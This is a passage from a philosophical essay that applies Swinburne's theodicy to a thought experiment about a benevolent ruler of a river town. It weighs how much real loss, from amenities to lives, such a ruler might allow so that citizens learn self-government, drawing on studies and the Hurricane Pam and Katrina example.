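A deception could be wrong even if nobody discovered it. Swinburne thinks God has a duty not to deceive people systematically about important matters unless they can find out the truth, and he rules out a virtual reality that nobody could detect. He thinks it would be wrong to let people make great sacrifices to help others who do not need help. A townsman who gave up his savings for farmers who never existed has a strong complaint against the ruler, even if doing so made him a better man.

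Swinburne does allow a teacher to show students a bad argument without saying whether it is valid, as long as they can work out the answer. He also suggests people should be able to discover most errors within a few years. So he might accept an occasional unannounced test that the ruler soon revealed, particularly if the town had agreed to such tests beforehand. Many companies already test their staff this way with simulated phishing emails.

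But serious floods reach the town only about once in thirty years. If the ruler staged one false emergency a year, there would be about thirty tests for every real flood, so an alarm would have only about a 3% chance of being real. People would either stop treating the tests as real emergencies or ignore the alarm when a flood came.

### From an ugly wall to a drowned street

Swinburne accepts that there is a limit to the harm God may allow but says it isn't obvious where it lies. For the river town, we can at least ask what each increase in the stakes would add.

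| What the town could lose | Example | Can anyone put it right? | Would people develop more than at the previous step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amenities | A hideous wall along the quay | Yes | Probably, because the decision now takes effect |
| Money | A costly wall that leaks | Yes, over time | Probably, in judging risks and sharing costs |
| Homes | An embankment that fails above the sixty lowest-lying houses | Partly | Unclear |
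| Lives | A late evacuation | No | No good evidence that they would |

The first step, from a pretend loss to a small real one, has the most support, mainly because turnout among 16-year-olds was higher in Norway's real elections than in Ghent's mock one. This rough comparison can't show whether the small stakes or the authority that came with them made the difference, but the ruler doesn't need to know, because it can grant both at little risk. Swinburne cites the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock for the view that people need less competence to make a choice they can reverse, so amenities are also a sensible place to begin.

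The risk of losing money also makes practice more useful. People tended to be more cautious and less generous when the money was real, so a town that has never risked its own budget has missed some useful practice, though we are inferring that making such choices repeatedly would develop people's capacity for self-government. Very large sums seem to add less, since the large bonus in Nairobi increased students' effort much more than their accuracy.

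The evidence is much weaker when homes are at stake. Jurors in serious cases did not go on to vote more than jurors in minor ones. The people who decide may also not be the ones who suffer the loss. Everyone has to look at an ugly wall, but when the town votes on an embankment that protects only the centre, most voters are risking somebody else's house and would lose nothing themselves by making a terrible mistake.

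The ruler could correct this by requiring the town to compensate anyone whose home its decisions destroyed. If each of the sixty houses was worth $200,000, the bill would be $12 million, or $2,400 for each of the 5,000 residents. The voters would then bear much of the cost of their mistake, and the ruler would not have rescued anybody. An owner who had lived in her house for forty years would still lose something money could not replace. She might reasonably ask for a veto, or at least for the chance to sell before the vote. If she chose to sell so that the river could flood her land, she would be showing the public spirit the ruler hoped for, without anyone's house flooding.

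The best argument for allowing worse losses is that real disasters sometimes move people to act when exercises do not. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent several days planning for an imaginary hurricane called Pam, which flooded New Orleans and killed tens of thousands of people. They had not finished the plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. Swinburne mentions the campaigns for better flood defences that followed, and the federal government eventually spent about $14 billion on those defences. But persuading people to pay for flood defences, as Katrina did, is different from making them better at governing. The exercise also involved officials, not the voters and members of Congress who would have had to find the money.

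Some evidence suggests that terrible experiences can make people more public-spirited. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) brought together studies from several countries and found that people exposed to war violence tended to take part more in local groups and behave more cooperatively afterwards, particularly towards their own community. This supports Hick more than Mill, because most of these people had suffered from decisions that others made. It therefore gives no reason to think that the town would learn more from a vote if the vote could kill someone. The studies could also only question survivors.

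Swinburne compares letting people hold one another's lives in their hands to letting someone have a gun, which he calls a mark of supreme trust. But hospitals train surgeons without letting them kill patients, and a trainee's work is still real if a senior surgeon takes over in time. The ruler could similarly let floods ruin the town's carpets and finances while promising that nobody would drown. The townspeople would readily believe this promise, because a benevolent ruler would want to keep it when the time came, but would not want to keep a promise not to help.

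Such a guarantee would still take away some of people's reason to help each other. Swinburne warns that people will stop helping the helpless if they know that someone more powerful always will. This does not always happen, since volunteers crew most of Britain's lifeboats even though the coastguard also has rescue helicopters. But a helicopter can be far away or busy, while the ruler's boats would always be nearby. To give local crews a reason to train, the ruler could let them go first whenever they had time to reach everyone, and send its own boats only when they did not. It would have to tell them about this arrangement, or it would be staging their rescues.
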